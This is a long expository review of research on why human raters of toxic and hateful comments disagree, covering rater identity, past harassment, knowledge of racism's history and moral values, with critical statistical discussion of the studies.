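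| Word | If the author belongs to the group | If the author does not |
|---|---|---|
| The n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| The f-slur | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "Bitch" | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For the n-word, the tool's scores were much closer to how the raters judged an outsider. It scored all 100 posts at 0.40 or higher, and its score for a post about getting drunk with friends was 0.74 higher than the share of raters who would report it if a Black author wrote it. This comparison is a little rough because it treats the score as a probability and compares it with the votes of only six people. But a tool that processes only the text can't adjust its score according to who wrote the post, as these raters did. Chance and colleagues oppose having software guess the author's identity because that would support surveillance.

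### Different cues, similar averages

Groups can respond to different features of comments and still give the same average rating. Suppose group A scores an openly insulting comment 4 and a coded insult 2, while group B scores both 3. Both groups average 3, although they differ by a point on each comment.

The same thing can happen in a regression. Suppose *x* measures how explicit a comment is, with an average of zero over all comments, and the gap between two groups on a given comment is *c* + *dx*. The average gap is then *c*, however large *d* is, because the *dx* terms cancel. To find out whether the groups respond to different cues, a researcher has to estimate *d*, the interaction.

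Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, tested whether the wording of comments predicted hate scores differently for white raters and raters of colour. They used 44,813 records from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, all for comments about people of colour, and represented each comment as a list of numbers that places texts with related words close together. White raters' records had slightly higher scores on average (0.07 against 0.03, on a scale with a standard deviation of 2.3). The difference in how wording predicted the two groups' scores was statistically significant, but it explained only 1.9% of the variation left over after accounting for the shared pattern and the average race gap. Violent words and comparisons to disease were more strongly associated with higher scores among white raters, while emotional commentary about race and Spanish-language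 quarrels within a community were more strongly associated with higher scores among raters of colour.

This seems to be weak evidence that some raters of colour recognise insults that white raters miss. When Ostrowicki and Plisiecki repeated the analysis with another set of word vectors, the interaction was about the same size, but only the Spanish-language theme reappeared. Themes such as academic credentials and car showrooms replaced the others.

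A more basic problem is that if a white rater and a Black rater judge the same comment, both records contain the same score. In a discussion thread about the corpus, *hatespeech 3-class column*, one of its creators explains that a comment's hate score combines the answers of everyone who rated it and adjusts for how strict each rater is. The difference between 0.07 and 0.03 could therefore exist only because white raters received comments that were slightly more hateful, and the interaction could also come from which comments each group received. Each person's answers contribute to the score, so some trace of real disagreement may remain, but the analysis can't isolate it. The analysis also treats all the records as independent.

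*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) instead used the individual answers from this corpus to compare how 4,276 people rated comments about Black people and comments about white people, after allowing for how hateful the comments were. For the typical Black rater, the odds of choosing a given answer over the next milder one were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white, compared with 0.97 times for the typical white rater. The two groups of raters overlapped widely, though. Maurer and colleagues found no combination of rater race and wording whose effect held up in this corpus, but they did not include the race of a comment's target, so the two results are compatible.

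Even a real difference in cues does not have to come from reading the words differently. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, Black raters found a blunt racist insult more disrespectful and humiliating than white raters did, although the two groups agreed on how violent it was and presumably both understood it.

### When context would settle the matter

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes two raters who both consider sarcastic attacks offensive, but one of them tends to miss the sarcasm. That rater makes mistakes by their own standard. If the two had different thresholds for "offensive", neither would be mistaken. This suggests testing which kind of disagreement it is by giving the rater the missing fact and seeing whether they want to change their answer.

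A rater who reports "Smoking 20 f*gs at once is insanity" as hate speech would presumably withdraw the report after learning that the word means cigarettes in Britain. The trans interviewee already knew that gay men reclaim the f-slur, and still did not regard it as theirs to use. More information about the word would not resolve that difference. In other cases, nobody has the fact that would settle the question.

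*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) reports that raters were unanimous about 66% of samples at first and, after long discussion, reached a consensus on all but one. The exception contained the Spanish word "monstruo" (monster), and nobody could tell what it referred to. Many of the original disagreements may have been oversights that other raters could point out, but the researchers had designed the discussion to produce consensus, so some raters may just have given way. The judgment of one English sample depended on whether the speaker was reclaiming the n-word, but the raters had been told not to draw conclusions about who was speaking.

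Experiments that show raters the surrounding conversation have had mixed results. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), raters judged 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic when they saw them alone, and 1.5% of another 10,000 when they also saw the discussion title and the comment being answered. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), raters judged each of 10,000 posts with and without context. Most toxicity scores stayed the same, and most of those that changed went down. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) also found mainly changes from toxic to non-toxic, and attributed them to the friendly or neutral tone of most of the conversations. The starting point probably also affects the direction of change, because when more than 99% of comments are rated non-toxic without context, almost any change has to be towards toxic.

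None of these results shows whether context reduces disagreement between social groups. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. Adding conversation narrowed the disagreement between in-group and other raters for posts about Asian and Black people but widened it for the other six groups. Context can supply a missing fact, but it also gives raters more text to interpret.

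Even complete knowledge of the writer may not settle whether coded language is harmful. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* notes that people sometimes pass on a dog whistle without knowing its second meaning. A rater who judges such a post by what the writer meant would call it harmless, but one who judges it by how the targeted group will take it would not. A toxic comment is commonly defined as one likely to make someone leave a discussion, which favours the second approach. If the immigrants on the neighbourhood forum take "new families" to mean them, they may leave even if the writer was only complaining about noisy children.

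## Having been a target: how experience of harassment and discrimination changes a judgement

A rater whose neighbours once petitioned to get her family out will probably read "before the new families moved in" as a complaint about the families, not about noise. Her past could affect her rating in at least three ways.

Having been harassed or discriminated against may help people recognise hostility, because they have heard such phrases before and know what tended to follow. If so, they should be stricter than others about coded insults but more lenient about remarks that only sound hostile, and the difference should be largest for comments about their own group. Outsiders who learn what targets know should start to give similar ratings.

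Having been a target may also make a person more alert. Someone who has suffered from overlooking a threat may prefer to flag a few harmless comments by mistake than miss another threat. She would then flag more comments of every kind, and giving the facts to people who haven't been targets would not close the gap between their judgements and hers.

Desensitisation works in the opposite direction. After hundreds of death threats, an ordinary insult may seem mild, so she would flag less.

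Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they answer yes. Suppose that 50 of 100 comments are hostile and the other 50 only look it:

| Rater | Hostile comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Recognises more | 40 | 5 | 45 |
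| More alert | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Desensitised | 20 | 4 | 24 |

The alert rater catches as many hostile comments as the rater who recognises more, but raises four times as many false alarms. How well a rater tells hostile comments from harmless ones is usually measured by *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of hostile comments that the rater flags, *F* is the share of harmless comments that the rater flags, and *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. *d*′ is about 2.1 for the rater who recognises more and close to 1.1 for each of the others.

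The calculation requires known correct answers, which nobody has for offensiveness. Most studies of raters can therefore report only something like the last column, which doesn't distinguish better recognition from slightly greater alertness.

### Targets and witnesses

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports ratings by 17,280 people in the United States of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and a rating of "moderately toxic" or worse counted as toxic. Of the participants, 29% said they had been the target of toxic content online, and 77% said they had witnessed it.

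The results are odds ratios. The odds of a toxic rating are the probability of giving one divided by the probability of not giving one. The last column below converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming that people without the trait call 30% of comments toxic.

| Trait | Odds of a toxic rating, compared with people without it | Comments rated toxic, if others rate 30% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ | 1.644 times | 41% |
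| Has been a target | 1.483 times | 39% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 1.126 times | 33% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | 0.780 times | 25% |

Each estimate holds the other traits constant, and all four are statistically significant. The model also widens the margins of error when people differ from one another more than chance would explain, which guards against the mistake in the original POPQUORN analysis.

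Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets empathise with whoever a comment might hurt, while witnesses compare it with worse things they have seen. If the two effects multiply, as they do in the model, the odds for someone who has been both a target and a witness are only 1.16 times those for someone who has been neither (1.483 × 0.780). Most targets of online abuse have presumably also seen it happen to others, so the typical target may be only a little stricter than someone with no experience of it.

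The experience may not have caused the difference, either. Participants answered the questions about their past after rating the comments, and Kumar and colleagues note that the comments may have influenced their answers. A person with a low bar for "toxic" will also remember more of the messages they received as toxic. This could produce the higher odds for targets even if harassment had no effect on judgement. It can't easily explain the lower odds for witnesses, because a low bar should make people report witnessing more as well. Those lower odds may arise because people who are hard to offend spend more time in places like 4chan, not because exposure dulled their reactions.

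The figure for LGBTQ+ participants is hard to interpret. It controls for whether a person had been a target, so it can't just reflect a higher rate of "yes" answers to that question. But the question did not distinguish one rude reply from years of threats. Kumar and colleagues propose that LGBTQ+ people notice hostile language that others miss. If so, the gap should be widest for comments about LGBTQ+ people, but the analysis averages over comments on every subject. A higher rate across all subjects fits general alertness at least as well.

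Strict ratings were also associated with religion: people who considered it very important had 1.84 times the odds of giving one compared with people who considered it unimportant, a larger difference than any in the table. Women and men did not differ significantly in how strictly they rated, although Kumar and colleagues cite a survey in which women reported more sexual harassment and men reported more physical threats and name-calling. Men were somewhat more likely than women to label a comment as a threat (1.158 times the odds), which may mean that experience affects the kind of abuse people notice more than the amount.

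### Missed harm and amplified harm

A closer test of recognition is to have people judge comments about their own group. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited three pools of American raters: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five members of each pool rated each of 25,500 comments on news articles. A third of the comments were about African Americans, a third about LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither group.

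The table gives each pool's odds of applying a label, compared with the control pool:

| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

African American raters were no stricter than the control pool about toxicity overall, but they saw slightly fewer insults and noticeably more threats. Most of the gaps are tiny, and the significance tests probably exaggerate how certain they are, because the statistical model was too small to include a separate effect for each rater. Goyal and colleagues say only that they used "hundreds" of raters. If there were 300, each gave about 1,275 ratings on average. If a quarter of the variation also came from stable differences between people, as in POPQUORN, the true standard errors would be about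 18 times as large as reported, and even the gap in threats could be due to chance.

Groups whose ratings differ little on average can still disagree sharply about particular comments. All five control raters called a comment with the phrase "he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist" toxic, but none of the African American raters did, presumably because they took it as a complaint about racism. The verdicts were reversed for a comment about a crime report, which remarked with feigned innocence that the story had left out the killer's race (black) and the victims' (white). Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did.

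Recognition would produce this pattern, with stricter ratings for a veiled attack and more lenient ones for a remark that only contains alarming words. But these examples come from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, and a search through 25,500 comments with five raters a side would turn up some complete reversals by chance. The specialised pools and the control pool differed by at least a point, on a four-point scale, for about 12% of comments. Of those, 71% mentioned one of the groups, compared with about 50% of the comments with no difference. Comments about race and sexuality may divide any ten people, so one would need to compare two control pools with each other to find out how much of the disagreement is due to identity.

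Suvarna and colleagues call it *missed harm* when out-group raters overlook harm that in-group raters see, and *amplified harm* when out-group raters see harm where in-group raters see none. Their dataset, ModelCitizens, has posts about eight groups. Three members of the group a post was about and three outsiders rated each post, and the 828 raters were all American. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

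That percentage means little by itself, because small panels can often disagree by chance. If a quarter of all people find a post toxic, whatever their group, two randomly chosen panels of three will reach different majority verdicts about 26% of the time. The direction of the disagreements is more informative, because chance would not favour either side. Outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than in-group raters to posts about Asian people, but higher ratings to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Amplified harm was also more common for posts about Jewish people, while the two kinds were fairly balanced for Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

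Missed harm was clearly the more common kind for only one of the eight groups, so being a target does not always make people stricter. A developer who expected in-group raters to find more harm would be wrong about most of these groups, and a filter trained on outsiders' ratings could remove posts that the people it is meant to protect consider harmless.

There are several possible reasons for this. In-group raters may recognise that a post is harmless, as the Black and LGBTQ+ raters of reclaimed slurs sometimes did, or they may have seen so much worse that it no longer bothers them. Outsiders may also have been guessing, since they were asked whether a post would be toxic *to the target group* and had to imagine other people's reactions. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that greater public sensitivity about some groups led outsiders to overestimate the harm to them. On this view, outsiders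 underestimate harm to Asian people because they have heard less about it. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

The direction of the difference may also depend on the material. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Sachdeva and colleagues found that Black raters judged comments about Black people more severely than white raters did, the opposite of the pattern in ModelCitizens. The comments in that corpus came from social media, whereas a language model wrote the posts in ModelCitizens. Black raters may find artificial insults less convincing.

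To test the effect of context, Suvarna and colleagues placed the posts in conversations that were also written by a language model. Adding these conversations made outsiders miss harm more often on average, though they still amplified harm more often than they missed it. Context tended to change verdicts from harmless to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and from toxic to harmless for posts about the other groups. So context can correct an oversensitive outsider, but it can also bring out harm that raters had not seen in the post alone.

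### Bringing experience to mind

Munir and colleagues tried to separate the effect of having had an experience from the effect of thinking about it while rating. They recruited some raters for their direct experience and had some talk about their own lives before the task. Raters counted as having direct experience if they had migrated (for posts on immigration), belonged to a minority faith (for posts on religion), or were anyone other than a heterosexual man (for posts on gender and sexuality). The posts were designed so that any offensive meaning could be denied, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

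Raters with and without this experience did not differ detectably in their harm ratings (*p* = .61), but this is weak evidence that experience doesn't matter. The recruited groups were broad, and the gap between them was about 0.13 points on the five-point scale, in the expected direction. With 52 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true gap of 0.3 points or more.

The conversation had a clearer effect. Sixty of the raters read about a local dispute, such as an angry town meeting over housing for migrants, and then answered roughly five questions from a chatbot about their own lives. The software turned their answers into a short first-person account, which they could reread while rating. They rated harm about a third of a point higher than the 44 raters who had no conversation (*p* = .029).

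Munir and colleagues conclude that experience works more like a state that a task can activate than like a fixed trait. The raters' written explanations give this some support. In a sample of 24 people, those who had the conversation justified 51% of their ratings by what they had lived through, their group membership or rhetoric they recognised, compared with 21% for the others. Justifications based only on the literal wording fell from 41% to 13%. The largest change was among people the researchers had not recruited for their experience. They often drew on something the recruitment questions had not covered, such as social class when judging posts about gender.

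Some raters may have written what they thought was expected of them. Two of the twelve people in the sample who had the conversation ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence about themselves, which looks more like compliance than reflection.

Munir and colleagues' main evidence against this is that agreement fell (Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.111 to 0.066). But the posts where harm ratings rose were mostly not the ones where opinions became more spread out. For posts about religion, the average harm rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33, while the spread of ratings for each post hardly changed. For posts about gender, the spread increased, but the average went from 2.94 to 2.88. A wish to please could explain the religion posts, where raters' scores rose together, but would not easily explain the gender posts, where some people's scores rose and others' fell. For immigration,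 the topic with the most raters, agreement did not fall at all (alpha was 0.082 without the conversation and 0.096 with it). Some people also go along with a study more than others do, which alone could widen the spread of ratings.

An equally long conversation about something unrelated would have been a better comparison than no conversation, because it would have shown whether the content of the memories mattered or just the invitation to reflect. The chatbot also added something the rater had not said in five of the twelve first-person accounts the researchers checked, so some raters may have been responding partly to those additions rather than to their own experience.

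Remembering did not always lead to a higher rating. Some raters explained a low rating by saying that they had never encountered the post's rhetoric before, which they took as a reason to believe the post was harmless.

### Do targets know something others don't?

Not recognizing a phrase is a poor reason to judge it harmless if the people who hear it most often know that it is harmful. Standpoint theory offers an argument that they do know more. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, thinkers such as the sociologists Dorothy Smith and Patricia Hill Collins and the political philosopher Nancy Hartsock adapted the Marxist idea of the standpoint of the proletariat. They argued that women and other groups with little power can have an advantage in understanding society because of their social position.

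*That's Above My Paygrade* (Tilton, 2024) gives the example of a philosophy department. A woman who works there can probably judge more accurately than a man whether the department is sexist, because she has better evidence and more reason to look for it. People in her position may also develop concepts for what happens to them and consider explanations that others overlook.

Most defenders of standpoint theory distinguish a social position, which everybody has, from a standpoint, which people reach only by thinking critically about how their society works. The theory doesn't hold that every member of a disadvantaged group knows better. Tilton argues that outsiders can reach a standpoint too. Some standpoint theorists deny this, but Tilton considers their view implausible, and also harmful because it gives people with power an excuse to remain ignorant.

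The theory predicts that targets, as raters, will on average recognise some hostile remarks that others miss, that they will disagree among themselves, and that outsiders can learn to see what they see. It does not predict that targets will always be stricter, since better evidence can also show that a remark is harmless. It also does not settle how offensive a remark is once everybody understands it. A target's greater distress may be a good reason to remove a comment, but it is not knowledge that outsiders lack.

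The "Marley hypothesis", named after the singer Bob Marley, holds that white Americans perceive less racism than Black Americans partly because they know less about past racism. This can be tested because knowledge of history, unlike a judgement of offensiveness, can be checked against the record. Nelson, Adams and Salter (2013), in *The Marley Hypothesis*, gave 199 white students at a Midwestern university and 74 Black students at two historically Black universities a true-or-false test that mixed documented events with invented ones. Students who simply believed any report of racism would have accepted the invented events too, so the test could distinguish knowledge from readiness to believe. The white students were worse at telling fact from fiction, and they perceived less racism in both particular incidents and society as a whole. The Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of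 “Post-Racial” Society and Other Denials of Racism May Reflect Ignorance* reports that the difference in knowledge accounted for part of the difference in perception.

This pattern is called mediation, because race appears to affect perception through knowledge. In its simplest form, the total gap in perceived racism is *c* = *c*′ + *ab*, where *a* is the gap in knowledge between the groups, *b* is how much more racism people perceive for each extra point of knowledge (comparing people of the same race), and *c*′ is the gap that remains. If *a* is close to zero, knowledge can't explain the difference, however strongly it affects perception.

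Later studies disagree about *a*. The Black and white students in the original study attended different universities, and historically Black universities may teach more about racism, so the gap could have come from schooling. *Ignoring History, Denying Racism* (Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and white students at one racially diverse university and again found that white students knew less, which helped explain why they perceived less systemic racism. But *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* (Strickhouser, Zell and Harris) reported two replications at a university in another region, and neither found a significant gap in knowledge, and so no mediation. The replications had 192 Black participants, more than the two earlier studies combined, so the different result is not obviously due to a small sample.

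The knowledge gap may exist in some places and not in others. Zell, who worked on the replications, told PsyPost in *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism* (2022) that earlier research suggests white people's knowledge of past racism varies by region and context. *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022) reports two studies of 463 white Americans, in which Republicans knew less about past racism than Democrats and perceived less racism today. Since everyone in these studies was white, the difference cannot come from having been a target of anti-Black racism. This fits Tilton's view that outsiders can acquire the relevant knowledge. But people who already think racism is common may read more about its history.

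Experiments give better evidence of causation. When Bonam and colleagues taught people how American housing policy had discriminated by race, those people acknowledged more systemic racism than a control group. In *On the Intentionality of Cultural Products*, participants who read about historical barriers facing Black Americans perceived more racism than those who read about Black achievements or were in a control group (*d* = 0.80, a large effect). The study had about forty participants, so the size of that effect is very uncertain, and the test of all three conditions together fell short of significance (*p* = 0.092). If the result holds up, which history people learn affects how much racism they perceive.

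No participant in these studies rated comments for an AI system, so the findings apply to raters only by analogy. The most recent study also suggests that targets' judgements don't depend on information alone. Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam (2025), in *Perceptions of racism in voter suppression*, found that historical knowledge helped explain the gap between Black and white participants only among people for whom their racial identity was important. They then recruited another 243 people and taught some of them about racism in the history of voting policy. The lesson worked best for Black and white participants who did not identify strongly with their race. White participants who did identify strongly perceived *less* racism after it. This result could be a fluke, because it comes from only part of a modest sample, but ignorance of the facts can't explain why people saw less racism after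 learning them. They may have felt that the lesson attacked their own group.

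## Moral values: what a person counts as wrong

People can agree on what a remark means and whom it will hurt, and still disagree about whether it is wrong. Two raters may both take "new families" to mean immigrants and expect the immigrants to feel unwelcome. One calls the comment offensive for that reason. The other thinks long-standing residents should be free to say they miss their old neighbourhood, even if that hurts some people. More information about the comment would not resolve the disagreement, because the raters care about different things.

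### Six kinds of moral concern

Most research on raters' values relies on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Haidt and Joseph first described in 2004. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* sums up the theory in four claims. People are born with a "first draft" of morality. The culture they grow up in edits this draft. Moral judgements start as gut reactions, and the reasons come afterwards. People have several basic moral concerns because living together posed several problems during human evolution.

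The original list had five moral foundations, which were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) split fairness into equality and proportionality, because a person can want hard work to be rewarded and also want a smaller gap between rich and poor. The paper's questionnaire, the MFQ-2, has six statements for each of the six foundations. People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and their score for a foundation is the average of its six ratings. The remarks in the last column of the table below are invented.

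| Foundation | Concern | A statement from the questionnaire, paraphrased | A remark that might offend a high scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Sparing others physical and emotional harm | We should care for people in emotional pain | A joke about a stranger's breakdown |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | The world would be better if everyone earned the same | "Why should cleaners get a say?" |
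| Proportionality | Rewards that match contributions | Harder workers should end up with more money | "She only got the prize out of pity" |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's own group | Children should learn to be loyal to their country | A sneer at the country's war dead |
| Authority | Respect for legitimate leaders and traditions | Obedience to parents is an important virtue | A pupil's insult to an elderly teacher |
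| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | The body is like a temple with something sacred inside | An obscene joke about a saint |

People who score high on a moral value aren't always stricter. Someone who values loyalty may resent the comment about new families if they count the newcomers as neighbours, but defend it if they don't.

### A survey in 21 countries

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of how these values relate to ratings. It produced the D3CODE dataset, in which 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, rated 4,554 English comments from social media. All the raters said they read and wrote English well. Half of the comments were ones that raters were likely to disagree on, 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10% contained moral language.

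Each person rated 40 items on a five-point scale and then filled in the MFQ-2. The averages show that the scale ran from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). Of the 40 items, 35 were real comments and five were harmless test sentences such as "Ditto to everything said here". The researchers dropped anyone who found a test sentence offensive. Three people from every region rated each set of 35 comments, so no region received nastier comments than another.

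Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. These differences remained after Davani and colleagues controlled for age, gender or social status, and among raters who received a definition of "offensive".

But the largest gap, 0.39 points, is small compared with the spread of ratings within these four regions, where standard deviations ranged from 1.19 to 1.48. Differences between people from the same country accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, about eleven times as much as country (2.9%) and region (0.7%) combined.

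Chinese participants gave especially low ratings, averaging below 0.6, which Davani and colleagues suggest could reflect Chinese norms or an unusual sample. Two thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50, a larger share than in any other country. Age is probably not the main reason, because controlling for it hardly changed the regional differences. The Chinese ratings also account for the Sinosphere's low average. China supplied 176 of the region's 540 participants. If they averaged at most 0.6 and the whole region averaged 0.80, the other three countries together must have averaged about 0.90 or more, which is higher than Oceania's average.

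*D3CODE* (2024), a companion paper by the same researchers about the dataset, reports that raters disagreed least over comments containing moral language, where values might seem most likely to divide them. The standard deviation of a comment's ratings averaged 0.31 for these comments, compared with 0.47 for comments that mentioned social groups. This is weaker evidence against the role of values than it looks, since some moral language, such as a plea to protect the weak, offends almost nobody. The program that picked out these comments was also trained on tweets whose moral content people often labelled differently. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) found only low to moderate agreement among the 23 people who labelled them.

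### From region to values to ratings

Davani and colleagues used mediation analysis to find out whether values explain the regional differences. The logic is the same as in the studies of the Marley hypothesis, with region in place of race and values in place of historical knowledge. The indirect effect *ab* is the regional difference in a value multiplied by the rise in ratings for each extra point on that value.

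The first link, from region to values, is strong for some foundations and weak for others. The reported test statistics imply that region accounts for about 25% of the variance in purity scores, 21% in loyalty, 14% in authority, 8% in proportionality, 5% in care and 2% in equality.

The second link, from values to ratings, seems to matter more. Only care and purity were significant mediators. Loyalty differed far more between regions than care did, but it can explain little of the gap in ratings if people from the same region give similar ratings whatever their loyalty scores. Care can explain more because it is more closely related to the ratings.

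The estimated indirect effects were −0.034 for care (*p* < 0.001) and −0.007 for purity (*p* = 0.004). An indirect effect here compares two regions, and it is negative if the second region scores lower on a value that goes with stricter ratings, so the minus signs don't mean that caring people are less easily offended. For example, if one region averages 4.00 on care and another 3.76, and each point of care adds 0.14 to the offensiveness rating, the lower care score reduces the second region's average rating by 0.24 × 0.14 ≈ 0.034. Davani and colleagues do not say which two regions their figures compare. Both effects are small, and even the larger one is less than a tenth of the 0.39-point gap between the strictest and most lenient regions.

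The calculation also assumes that a value has the same effect everywhere, but in the Sinosphere, higher care and purity scores went with lower ratings. Davani and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese data. Leaving China out changed the care estimate to −0.043 and roughly doubled the purity estimate to −0.015.

Another reason to doubt the result for purity is that one of the six purity statements is about being upset when people use foul language "like it is nothing", which is close to a measure of how offensive someone finds swearing. This statement alone could produce the whole association. Suppose that people who score one point higher on it rate comments 0.05 points higher, and that the other five statements have no effect of their own. If it is as closely tied to the overall purity score as the others are on average, each extra point of purity will still appear to add 0.05 points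 to the rating, which is the slope the study found for individual differences in purity.

But raters do raise purity concerns without a questionnaire. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied 5,372 comments that raters wrote while judging AI-generated images. The form asked about bias, sexual content and violence, but raters also expressed disgust and other concerns that the researchers, using a language model, classed as purity. A third of the 637 raters wrote no comments.

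### What mediation cannot prove

The figures −0.034 and −0.007 are called "average causal mediation effects", but a survey like this can't show that values cause ratings. Participants filled in the questionnaire after rating the comments, so the insults they had just read may have made some of them feel more strongly about care. The same data would support a model in which ratings affect values. If regions differ in ratings, and strict raters within each region have higher care scores, an analysis that treats ratings as the mediator will find an indirect effect too.

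A third factor, such as religion or a habit of choosing high numbers on any scale, could also raise both scores. Such a habit would make a person look both more caring and more easily offended, and it may well vary by region. *D3CODE* sorted the raters into six clusters by their moral scores. The cluster that agreed most with all six foundations consisted mainly of people from South Asia (which here includes Singapore), sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. Another cluster agreed least with nearly all the foundations, and most of its members came from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere.

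But such a habit can't easily explain the whole pattern, because it would also raise the scores for loyalty and authority, and those foundations did not mediate the regional differences.

### The country's values and the person's

Davani and colleagues also asked whether ratings depend more on a person's own values or on the values of their country. They split the care score of each person *i* in country *c* into two parts:

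Careᵢ = Care*c* + (Careᵢ − Care*c*)

The first part is the average for the country and the second is the person's deviation from it. If the average in a country is 4.0, someone who scores 4.5 has a deviation of 0.5. A regression on both parts gave these estimates of how much the rating rises for each point:

| | Country average | Personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.27 (*p* = 0.087) | 0.14 (*p* < 0.001) |
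| Purity | 0.05 (*p* = 0.530) | 0.05 (*p* < 0.001) |

Davani and colleagues conclude that ratings depend mainly on individual values, because only people's deviations from their country's average were statistically significant. But for care, the estimate for the country average is almost twice as large as the estimate for personal deviations. It fell short of significance because it is based on 21 countries, while the estimate for personal deviations is based on 4,309 people.

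A *p*-value of 0.087 implies a standard error of about 0.16, so the true country effect could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to nearly 0.6. The individual and country estimates for care differ by only 0.13, less than one standard error. If the estimates stayed the same, the country effect would become significant with about 28 countries, but showing that it is larger than the individual effect would take about 120. For purity, the two estimates are identical. A sample of 21 countries is therefore too small to show that a point of personal care matters more than a point of national care.

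A single country can also change the results. Davani and colleagues tested whether people in countries culturally closer to the United States gave lower ratings. The relationship was significant when they excluded China (*p* = 0.005) but not when they included it (*p* = 0.18). Recruiting only people fluent in English may also have made the national samples more alike than the countries are.

The conclusion may be right in a different sense, because how much people value care varies more within countries than between them. Personal deviations from a country's average can therefore account for more of the total variation in ratings, even if each point of deviation has a smaller effect.

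The study's abstract describes moral values as far more important than geography, but its figures do not support this. The 39.5% of variance between individuals includes everything stable about a person, from experience to how they use a rating scale. If care scores within a country have a standard deviation of one point, which is generous because most people score high, an effect of 0.14 per point explains a variance of about 0.02. That is roughly 1% of the total variance in ratings, which is about 1.7, compared with 3.6% for country and region together. The other foundations might add something, but Davani and colleagues tested each one separately, and the effects can't simply be added because the scores overlap.

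Grouping the raters gives a similar result. *D3CODE* divides agreement within a group by agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another. Six of the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1, from 1.15 to 1.36, but only one of the six moral clusters did. That cluster, whose members had low purity scores and moderate scores on the other moral values, had the highest ratio (1.46). The people who agreed least with the moral statements agreed less with one another than with outsiders (0.75), perhaps because they shared only a reluctance to endorse general statements.

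Care seems to be related to ratings, even if the effect is small. When Maurer and colleagues reanalysed D3CODE, it was the only rater trait to hold up on its own in both halves of the data. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but both halves used the same questionnaire and the same comments, so any flaw in the questionnaire would affect both.

Age and gender may be poor substitutes for asking about values. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people judge "cancelling", found no significant relationship between its raters' moral scores and their gender, age or role in the study. However, one of its moral clusters contained 32% of the women and 20% of the men, so the study could have missed a modest gender difference.

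### Sentences that offend only some people

Values can matter a lot for particular remarks even if a general score for care predicts little. In *The Relevance of Value Systems for Offensive Language Detection*, Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2026) tested this with sentences that contain no insult. They chose 212 controversial topics, such as guns and pornography, and wrote 12 plain sentences about each, in which, for example, a person approves of something, does it, avoids it or stops others from doing it.

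The raters were Americans who identified as believing Christians, conservatives, liberals or ecologically minded people. They imagined overhearing someone say each sentence about a friend who shared their values, and said whether they found it offensive. Five people from each group rated each sentence, and the majority answer counted as the group's answer.

Of the 2,532 sentences, 1,339 (53%) offended at least one group, but only 152 (6%) offended all four. That is still far more than the 13 or so expected if the groups' verdicts were unrelated. Christians tended to be the only ones offended by sentences about casino gambling or death metal, ecologically minded people by those about fast fashion or eating meat, and liberals by those about Fox News or private prisons. All four groups tended to object to caning children.

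The groups found similar shares of the sentences offensive, between 24% and 29%, partly because of the choice of topics. When Wiegand and colleagues repeated the exercise with sentences written by online workers, liberals found 43% offensive and Christians 22%.

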